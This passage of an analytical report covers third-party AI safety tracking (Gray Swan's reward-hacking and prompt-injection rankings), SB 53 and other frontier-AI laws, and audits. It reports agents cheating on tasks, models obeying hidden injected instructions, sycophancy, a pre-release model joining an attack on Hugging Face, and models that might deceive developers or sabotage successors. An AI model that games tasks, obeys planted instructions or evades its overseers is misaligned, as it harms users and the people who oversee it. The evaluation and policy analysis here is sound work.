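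Differences in how the models are deployed are harder to control for. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the model alone, while a closed model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can add filters. Those filters may explain part of the gap between open and closed models on the tracker. The comparison is still fair for companies that host an open-weight model themselves. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, told TechCrunch that these companies want to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in" by default, iAfrica reports.

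A model's settings can also affect its results. In a Cisco test of 15 closed models, attacks spread over several messages succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 88.3% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Testing every model at its default settings would be consistent, but it could rank a model low because of a setting its users can change.

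Coverage also varies. Gray Swan has results for 54 models on each of its chemical and biological benchmarks but for only 20 on reward hacking. The report on GPT-6.2 Astra contains 16 results, and the one on Gemini 4 Neon contains eight. A blank on this tracker is a gap in Gray Swan's testing, so it doesn't count against the developer. These gaps may be hard to close. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how rising computing costs and the pace of new releases are putting pressure on the people who test models.

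### Reward hacking

An agent is *reward hacking* when it gets a good result through a shortcut instead of doing the task. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives the example of an agent that fakes a 3D rendering with an image generator. Gray Swan has agents do ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, calculates the share of each scenario's runs in which the agent cheated, and averages the 25 shares.

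| Model | Developer | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's front page, and the others from iAfrica's summary of TechCrunch's report. The seven best models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot did badly, but closed models had the two highest rates. The rates for Google's three models in the table differ so much that a company average would mislead anyone choosing between them.

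An average over 25 scenarios can hide a concentrated problem. Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, which would matter to someone whose work resembles that one. The order at the top is also fragile, because a difference of 7.5 points in a single scenario would be enough to produce Astra's 0.3-point lead over Sol. But no plausible amount of noise would close the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

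### Prompt injection

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* explains that Gray Swan's prompt-injection figure is the probability that at least one of 15 different attacks with hidden instructions succeeds. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest figure, 2.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64.7% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 94.3%.

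Google has the best model on this test and the worst on reward hacking. Obeying a stranger's hidden instructions is a different fault from cheating unprompted, so a buyer can infer little about one from a low rate of the other.

Each of these figures should be reported with the number of attempts allowed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an older Gray Swan test, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, and at least one of 100 attacks succeeded 63% of the time. The tracker's chemical and biological results are for one attempt, so Astra's 2.9% on biological misuse is not directly comparable to Argon's 2.3% on prompt injection, which is the rate when attackers get 15 attempts.

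### Looking for the developer's own figure

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rate comparable to Astra's 0.8%. Its card for the earlier GPT-6 Astra covers narrower questions, such as whether the model respects warnings, is honest about its coding work, and stays within its permitted target in the honeypot test. The tracker's 0.8% doesn't independently confirm GPT-6 Astra's 0.0% on the honeypot test, because the two figures describe different models and difficult hacking problems are not ordinary tasks.

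The prompt-injection results have a different problem because developers' published figures may already come from Gray Swan. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that, on Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% for 15. The comparison probably comes from Anthropic. If so, it counts as self-reported, although an outside company designed the test.

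Opus 5's 2.0% is lower than the 2.3% that put Gemini 4 Argon first on the tracker, so either Opus 5 isn't in the tracker's ranking or the test has changed. A change is quite likely, because Gray Swan's changelog refers to "Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark 2.0", while The Space Lab's account of the summer comparison mentions 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios but no version number. Merging the two sets of results would rank Anthropic ahead of Google even though Opus 5 may have taken an easier test.

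A second outside test of cheating offers a closer comparison than anything from the developers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, runs CheatBench, which gives Opus 5.5 a cheating probability of 11%, according to IT Brew. Gray Swan's figure for the same model is 4.1%. There are several possible causes:

- The tasks differ, and some offer more tempting shortcuts. METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one early set of tasks, as MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, another test of agents with tools, the rates for 13 models ran only from 0% to 13.9%.
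- The testers may define cheating differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes any action outside the scope of the task that serves as a shortcut, and found that every model it tested attempted something of the kind, according to National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”*. Counting only successful cheating would give lower rates.
- The instructions may differ. Mantas Mazeika of CAIS told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes control the tendency.
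- The model's effort setting, its tools or the version on the day of the test may not have matched.

The difference in ranking is more troubling than the gap. On CheatBench, Opus 5.5 was the most honest model and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next with 39%, so any OpenAI model in that ranking must have scored at least 39%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, OpenAI's models took the first four places, ahead of Opus 5.5. CheatBench may have tested older OpenAI models, which would explain much of the difference. Until someone runs the same versions on both benchmarks, the finding that OpenAI's models cheat least should be limited to Gray Swan's 25 scenarios. Grok and at least some Gemini models cheated a lot on both tests, and a buyer can rely more on that result.

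### Gray Swan's customers and partners

Gray Swan also works for the developers whose models it ranks. According to UA.News, it funds the public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions. It publishes an independence policy alongside its methodology. These are sensible protections against a developer paying for a particular result or blocking a bad one. They help less if most of Gray Swan's revenue comes from developers, because a firm can soften a finding to keep a customer without being asked.

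A conflict-of-interest policy is most useful when it contains figures. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. It also promises to disclose any evaluation that a developer paid for. Readers of Gray Swan's policy should likewise look for the share of income from tested developers and a list of paid work.

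Gray Swan also has a personal tie to OpenAI through Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and later became chair of its safety committee. An OpenAI model now leads Gray Swan's reward-hacking table. This is not evidence of bias, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly in the summer prompt-injection comparison. But Gray Swan should disclose the connection on the page that shows the ranking.

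Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that even the evaluators' shared standard, AEF-1, leaves such ties largely unexamined. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that the standard can't address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That worry applies less to Gray Swan's testing of released models, which it can use without an invitation, but applies fully to the contracts it may want from the same companies.

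Nvidia is a partner in 12 of the benchmarks and also has models on the tracker. The results don't suggest favouritism. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last on prompt injection and was the easiest model to break in the November competition, where 11.4% of attempts succeeded. But the results can't show whether a partner influenced the choice of tests. A company that helps to write a benchmark knows what it measures and can train for it, even if it never sees the private items. Publishing who wrote which items would let readers judge each partner's influence.

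Gray Swan has its own commercial interest in the results. On 2 December it added prompt-injection results for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". Gray Swan has used the name Cygnet for its own hardened models, so this is presumably a version of Nemotron with Gray Swan's protection. Testing it is reasonable, and buyers may well want the result, but Gray Swan would then be writing the test, running it and selling the product being tested. The unprotected model scored 94.3% on the same test. The same changelog entry mentions a "Meta credit" on the reward-hacking benchmark, which suggests that another developer contributed to that benchmark.

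### What a released model can't reveal

Testing a model through public access is a poor way to find out what it could do without its safeguards. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, and the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A tester with an ordinary account might have seen only refusals.

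One safeguard can also hide another's failure. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of one model, which OpenAI made available from 26 October, three weeks before the release. With the full production safeguards on, the model refused every request in a test about evading DNA-synthesis screening. When OpenAI switched off the separate biological filters, an early version rarely refused. The filters had therefore accounted for nearly all the refusals, and the model would rarely have refused anyone who got past them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. A tester with access only to the production version would have seen every request refused both before and after the fix.

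Gray Swan can't test a model that its developer hasn't released, either. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" carried out the July attack on Hugging Face during testing. A public tracker that covers only released models would have had no entry for the more capable model at the time of the attack.

A developer's staff may use even a released model with looser filters, wider permissions and far more computing power than a customer gets. Outside testers who check whether an agent cheats in 25 scenarios over a public connection learn little about what it does with access to the company's own code and training systems. To find that out, they would need internal logs and the right to question staff, which only an audit with inside access provides.

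## From voluntary cards to legal duties and audits: California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. The law sets a deadline and a penalty, both of which the White House commitments of 2023 lacked. Neither California nor any other American state yet requires AI developers to undergo an outside audit, although Illinois will from 2028.

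### Who has to publish, and what

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by training in stages. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

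Every frontier developer must publish seven basic facts when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. These are its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, carried out under its own safety framework
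- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- what else it did to follow the framework

A developer can put all of this in a system card, which the law names as an acceptable format.

In SB 53, "catastrophic risk" covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

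Under SB 53, a model above the computing threshold needs a report even if its developer already sells a better model, a case the 2023 commitments left open. A company could therefore no longer skip the card for a model like GPT-4.1 because it isn't at the frontier. Releasing a model weeks before its safety results, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would also break the law if the model were above the threshold.

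Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above the law's computing-power threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on disclosure of computing power in the 2025 transparency index. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can check who is covered.

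### What remains voluntary

Much of a typical system card is outside the scope of SB 53. The table applies the legal text to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is one interpretation, and a court could interpret the law differently.

| Part of the card | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Summary required |
| Cyber | Summary required where the risk is an attack without human oversight |
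| Alignment | Summary required where the risk is a model escaping control |
| Automated AI research | Unclear, because it isn't one of the three dangers but is part of Anthropic's framework |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias | Voluntary |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Voluntary, unless it matters to one of the three dangers |
| Model welfare and general capabilities | Voluntary |

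Even where the law requires a summary of results, it doesn't mention numbers. A developer needn't name the test, the snapshot or the harness, and it needn't give a human baseline or a margin of error. The following invented paragraph, together with the seven basic facts, could plausibly be enough:

> We assessed the model for catastrophic risks under our framework, and it did not reach any of our thresholds. One outside organisation took part in the biological tests. We applied the safeguards the framework calls for.

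A ledger could copy only "threshold not reached" from this. STREAM would suit the missing details, at least in chemistry and biology, but California only encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices.

The law also has no rule on how to record corrections. A developer that quietly changed a score a week after release might violate the ban on misleading statements, but it wouldn't have to keep a changelog like the one in Anthropic's Fable 5 card.

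### Redactions, false statements and fines

A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Nobody else has to approve the redactions. STREAM is stricter because it relies on an independent body to vouch for withheld details.

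No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time.

This exception makes it hard to punish a disputed judgement. Anthropic, for example, could probably defend its verdict on Mythos 5.2 and AI research as reasonable, whether or not it was right. An invented test score would be much easier to punish, provided someone discovered it.

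The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Late amendments cut the limit from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model and publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

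A large developer can also be fined for failing to follow its own safety framework. This may matter more than the reporting rules, because it gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. But each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, even to drop an inconvenient promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

Because of the same late amendments, the public won't see large developers' required assessments of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. The developers send summaries only to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The public report is due only when a model goes to outside users, so no report would have been required for the more capable unreleased model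 that took part in the July attack on Hugging Face.

### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed guide to putting the law into practice. Scott Singer was its lead writer, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published it on 10 November. Its summary concentrates on decisions California still has to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The summary does not give a rate of compliance.

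"Trust but verify" in the title means that the law trusts companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues see this as a way for lawmakers to avoid choosing between acting early, which may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting, which may leave them acting too late. Under SB 53, lawmakers can at least collect evidence for later laws.

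They recommend that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

Better incident reports are needed because the legal definition is narrow. A "critical safety incident" generally requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and happened during an evaluation, so it may well not have qualified. OpenAI itself asked in August for the law to cover conduct of this kind. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models in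 training or evaluation for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security and expose confidential information.

Three contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations affected by the law: one writer to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves. They show how few people work on this subject without a tie to the companies or the regulator, but they don't discredit the report.

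There is little other evidence of the law's effect in its first year. Anthropic and OpenAI published cards for their main releases in 2026, but they were already doing so before the law existed. xAI provides better evidence, because it published its first extensive model card with Grok 4.6, seven months after SB 53 took effect. That evidence is still weak, since a few paragraphs would have met the legal duty and xAI may have had other reasons. The state's first public summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027 and will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

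### Anthropic's case for a law, and the case against this one

In July 2025, two months before the governor signed SB 53, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) called for a similar law. The proposed law would require developers to publish safety frameworks and to issue a system card at each release, updating it if they substantially revised the model. Small companies would be exempt, and one suggested cutoff was about $100 million in annual revenue, which is lower than California's.

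Anthropic made three main arguments:

- Developers already published these documents voluntarily and could stop. A legal duty would prevent them from withdrawing the disclosures as models became more powerful.
- If lying about compliance were illegal, an employee who exposed a lie would be reporting a crime or civil offence, and existing whistleblower protections would apply.
- Test methods become outdated within months, so a government that prescribed them in detail would soon be enforcing bad ones.

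The first argument is convincing, but it concerns whether a card exists, not how good it is. Under SB 53 a company must keep publishing something, but it could replace a 300-page card with a three-page one. The third argument has some support, since tests such as the virology one have become saturated. That is a reason not to fix a list of tests, but a much weaker reason not to require developers to report the snapshot, the number of attempts and the baseline for whichever tests they choose.

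The most serious criticism is that nobody has to check what a company publishes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's view that the law "does a little, not enough".

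SB 53 lets the state receive reports and sue, but it doesn't give anyone a right to inspect a company or test an unreleased model. The legal text therefore supports the critics more than the Carnegie report, which claims that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. Late amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester under contract who noticed that a card misrepresented the results would have less protection than an employee.

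Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles for governing AI and finds that it matches them only partially or vaguely. It concludes that the law only requires companies to disclose their intentions, whereas safety requires demonstrated ability and verified compliance. That is slightly too harsh, because large developers must also summarise their results. But without verification, the state has to rely on the companies' own accounts of both their plans and their results.

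Others like the law because it requires so little. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* prefers it to SB 1047, a more burdensome bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, because the newer law leaves room for experiment while giving the state timely information. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, also value the law as a way to produce evidence. Both defences depend on the information being good enough to act on, which the law does little to ensure.

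An earlier draft of SB 53 required large developers to undergo annual outside audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing profession time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers dropped the requirement. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor.

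### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Two other states have passed laws modelled partly on California's, and the EU has gone about it differently.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Computing threshold | Main difference from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Another state enforces similar duties |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Signed on 6 July 2026, audits start in 2028 | 10²⁶ | Annual independent audits |
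| EU Code of Practice | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | 10²⁵ | Developers send model reports to the AI Office |

The dates for the state laws come from Tam's *United States* and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If they are right, labs with modest revenue will increasingly have to publish the seven basic facts. The three state laws apply to any developer whose models are available in those states, including foreign ones. Most of the 857 Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis counted were probably far too small to qualify.

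Under the European Code of Practice, developers write model reports mainly for the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The advantage over a public card is that a regulator can ask questions and see details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. But people who compile third-party ledgers can't copy numbers from reports they can't see, so Europe's lower threshold covers more models without necessarily giving the public more safety numbers.

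CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American bills with foreign rules and finds that the modest bills, which largely copy what companies already do, are the ones that became law. This helps explain why the statutory report closely resembles a thin system card. It also means that the laws so far require companies to follow ordinary practice, but not the best practice.

Federal action could undo some of this. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that discourages states from regulating AI. Congress is considering several bills but has passed none. In November 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft would require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce, who would have to report an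 imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incidents. Anthropic is now asking for considerably more than in July 2025, when its proposal didn't include outside reviews.

### What an audit adds to a published card

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims and an assessment of its practices against relevant standards. The auditor gets deep access to non-public information, which could include a model's inner workings, its training process, records of how the company used its computing power and made decisions, and interviews with staff.

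They argue that better publication can't replace this. Many details are confidential for good reason, and readers of a public document rarely learn the exact test conditions or whether the company softened or left out bad results. An auditor with access to the company's records might find a test the company never mentioned.

A deeper audit can confirm more, and the paper divides audit depth into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The examples in the last column don't come from the paper.

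| Level | What the auditor relies on | A claim it might confirm |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited access and a good deal of information from the company, mainly about one system | Mythos 5.1's virology score of 0.58 came from the helpful-only version |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | The developer published the results of all its biological tests, including the bad ones |
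| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems and procedures | Staff apply the promised safeguards to every powerful model used internally |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to rule out serious deception by the company | The developer hasn't hidden a more dangerous model from the auditors |

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet perform an audit at the two highest levels, which need new technology and new ways of organising the work. So for now, auditors cannot rule out that a determined company is deceiving them.

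METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, published ten months after the paper, had some features of AAL-2, such as long access to internal data. But it addressed one main question, while AAL-2 calls for a view of the company's risks as a whole.

Like a safety score, a correct audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes its model or filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A ledger that listed a model as "audited" would need to include at least the audit's level, its date and those conditions.

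The scope of an audit matters as much as its depth. The audits in California's abandoned draft would have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocol. A company with a vague protocol could pass such an audit easily, even if its models were dangerous. Illinois' annual audits, which Tam describes as compliance audits, could have the same weakness. To address this, the paper recommends that auditors be able to choose their own measures and also judge a company against the law and industry best practice.

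California has also started to regulate AI auditors, though it does not require anyone to hire one. Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* summarises. AB 1405 requires auditors who check compliance with state AI law to register by 2029, keep their records for ten years and avoid conflicts of interest. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". An audit may help a company that is later sued over harm caused by its AI. Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

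The order also convened a group of experts, who reported on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they recommend that the state set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They also want the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. None of these legislative proposals is law yet. The testing requirement would go well beyond SB 53, because the state would no longer depend on companies to set the standard and report on themselves.

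### The industry's own plans

In September 2026 the largest developers also began work on a private alternative. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was discussing a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They were modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. By the end of the month they had named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies had at first wanted federal oversight. By early December there was no clear sign that the body had started work.

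Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed something similar in July, an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before their release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive computing power and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that people become frightened when they suspect that some company won't do the right thing, and that coordination would give developers enough time to work safely.

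This is a reasonable case. A shared body could run the same tests on every company's models, as Gray Swan does, but before the models are released.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to the largest companies deciding who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. A test that costs millions of dollars to run would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could bankrupt a smaller rival. Cohere has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and has less of one, has similar doubts. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that labs could coordinate on safety, Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" and warned of "moat digging", according to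 Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

Smaller developers could get seats on the board and pay fees in proportion to their revenue, which would answer part of Gomez's complaint. But a body funded and run by the developers would still have little reason to publish results that embarrass all of them.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump, according to NDTV Profit. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It isn't legally enforceable. The accord goes further than the 2023 White House commitments by accepting an outside auditor, but its value will depend on who the auditors are, what they can see and whether they can publish it.

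A still newer pledge is even more general. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which commit developers to a "human-centred" approach to AI. The principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland.

### Auditors who depend on the companies

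All of these plans need evaluators willing to deliver bad news to the companies that give them access. Evaluators now usually work under contracts with the developers they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the new auditor laws, sees this as a possible conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators.

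The contract can matter even if the developer doesn't pay for the assessment. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers have a lot of influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and what becomes public, and that outsiders rarely see the terms. Many of these researchers work at organisations that test AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the problem well but would also gain from a rule requiring more audits.

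They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and developers to accept standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction, and for new ways of paying for audits. An independent supervisor would check the auditors' work.

California's AB 1405 covers only some of this. An audit firm can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months. As Mondaq describes it, that waiting period applies to people who come from the company, not to auditors who hope to work there. AB 1405 also has a more general ban on financial, business and employment interests that would impair an auditor's objectivity. That ban might cover a pending job offer, but it presumably can't cover the ordinary audit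 fee, since otherwise no company could pay for an audit.

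## What the collected numbers can and cannot establish

An auditor can confirm a developer's claim, but someone still has to work out what follows from it. The same is true of all the records covered so far, which support different conclusions because their numbers come from different sources and are checked in different ways.

| Case | Source of the numbers | Who ran the tests | Check | Conclusion it supports |
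|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards | The developer's results | Mostly the developer | The developer reviews its own work | The developer reports this result under these conditions |
| STREAM | Developers' reports | Mostly the developer | Graders look for up to 28 details | Outsiders have, or lack, enough detail to judge the test |
| Free Systems' *Model Cards* | Cards and launch pages | Developers and some outsiders | Little beyond the copying | Someone published this number for this model |
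| *Evaluation Cards* | Papers, leaderboards, test logs | Developers and outsiders | Software looks for missing settings and conflicting scores | Published scores agree, disagree or lack context |
| SemiAnalysis' count | Developers' documents | Mostly developers | Researchers look for any safety result | The documents searched contain a result, or none |
| The transparency index and the AI Safety Index | Public documents, company reports, surveys | Developers and some outsiders | Researchers award points, or experts award grades | One company discloses more, or seems to manage risk better, than another |
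| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan's results | Gray Swan | Every model gets the same tasks | One model failed less often than another on these tasks |
| SB 53 | Developers' summaries | Developers, sometimes outsiders | None routinely, but the state can sue over false statements | A large developer has made a claim it can be fined for |

None of the conclusions in the last column is that a model is safe.

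### From a ledger entry to "safe"

To reach that conclusion from a good score in a ledger, a reader has to accept eight claims:

1. The ledger keeper copied the number correctly.
2. The developer reported it truthfully.
3. The developer tested the version that people now use.
4. The testers tried hard enough to draw out the behaviour.
5. The test measures the hazard.
6. The developer didn't leave out worse results.
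7. The model behaves in use as it did in the test.
8. The remaining risk is acceptable.

A reader who is 95% confident of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% confident of all eight, because 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. The other 34% is the chance that at least one claim in the argument from this number is false. It isn't the chance that the model is dangerous, since a safe model can have a badly reported score.

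A ledger keeper working alone can confirm only that a number was copied correctly, by checking the source and any revisions to it. The keeper can also catch some false reports by finding contradictions, such as the two passages in Anthropic's 5.1 card that name different snapshots for the virology test, but will miss a false number that is consistent with everything else reported. Someone with access to the developer's test logs might find it, although nobody can yet audit deeply enough to rule out deliberate deception.

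An outsider can rerun a public test on the released model and notice that the score has changed, but usually can't tell whether the model, its filters or its system prompt caused the change. An auditor can find out from the company's records, but the answer holds only until the next update. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved version that a company is about to release. Some of the worst risks may arise much earlier, when staff are already using the model inside the company and there is no released version to check. For example, a model with goals its developer didn't intend might try to sabotage its successor.

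Outside testers can prove that the elicitation was too weak by getting a higher score. If skilled testers repeatedly fail to get one, the claim that the elicitation was strong enough becomes more believable, but it remains unproven because the next tester may have a better idea.

Specialists can judge whether a test measures the hazard by comparing it with what an attacker would have to do, but only if someone has thought to write the test. Transformer mentions an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, which outside experts might have caught. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that the results become more variable as testers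 move from a single model to a system and then to several agents.

No current method can establish whether a model will behave in use as it did in a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the specific test settings. Harm also depends on the company's arrangements, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces. Such testing reveals little about these arrangements. An evaluator inside the company can inspect them, but still has to predict what the model will do.

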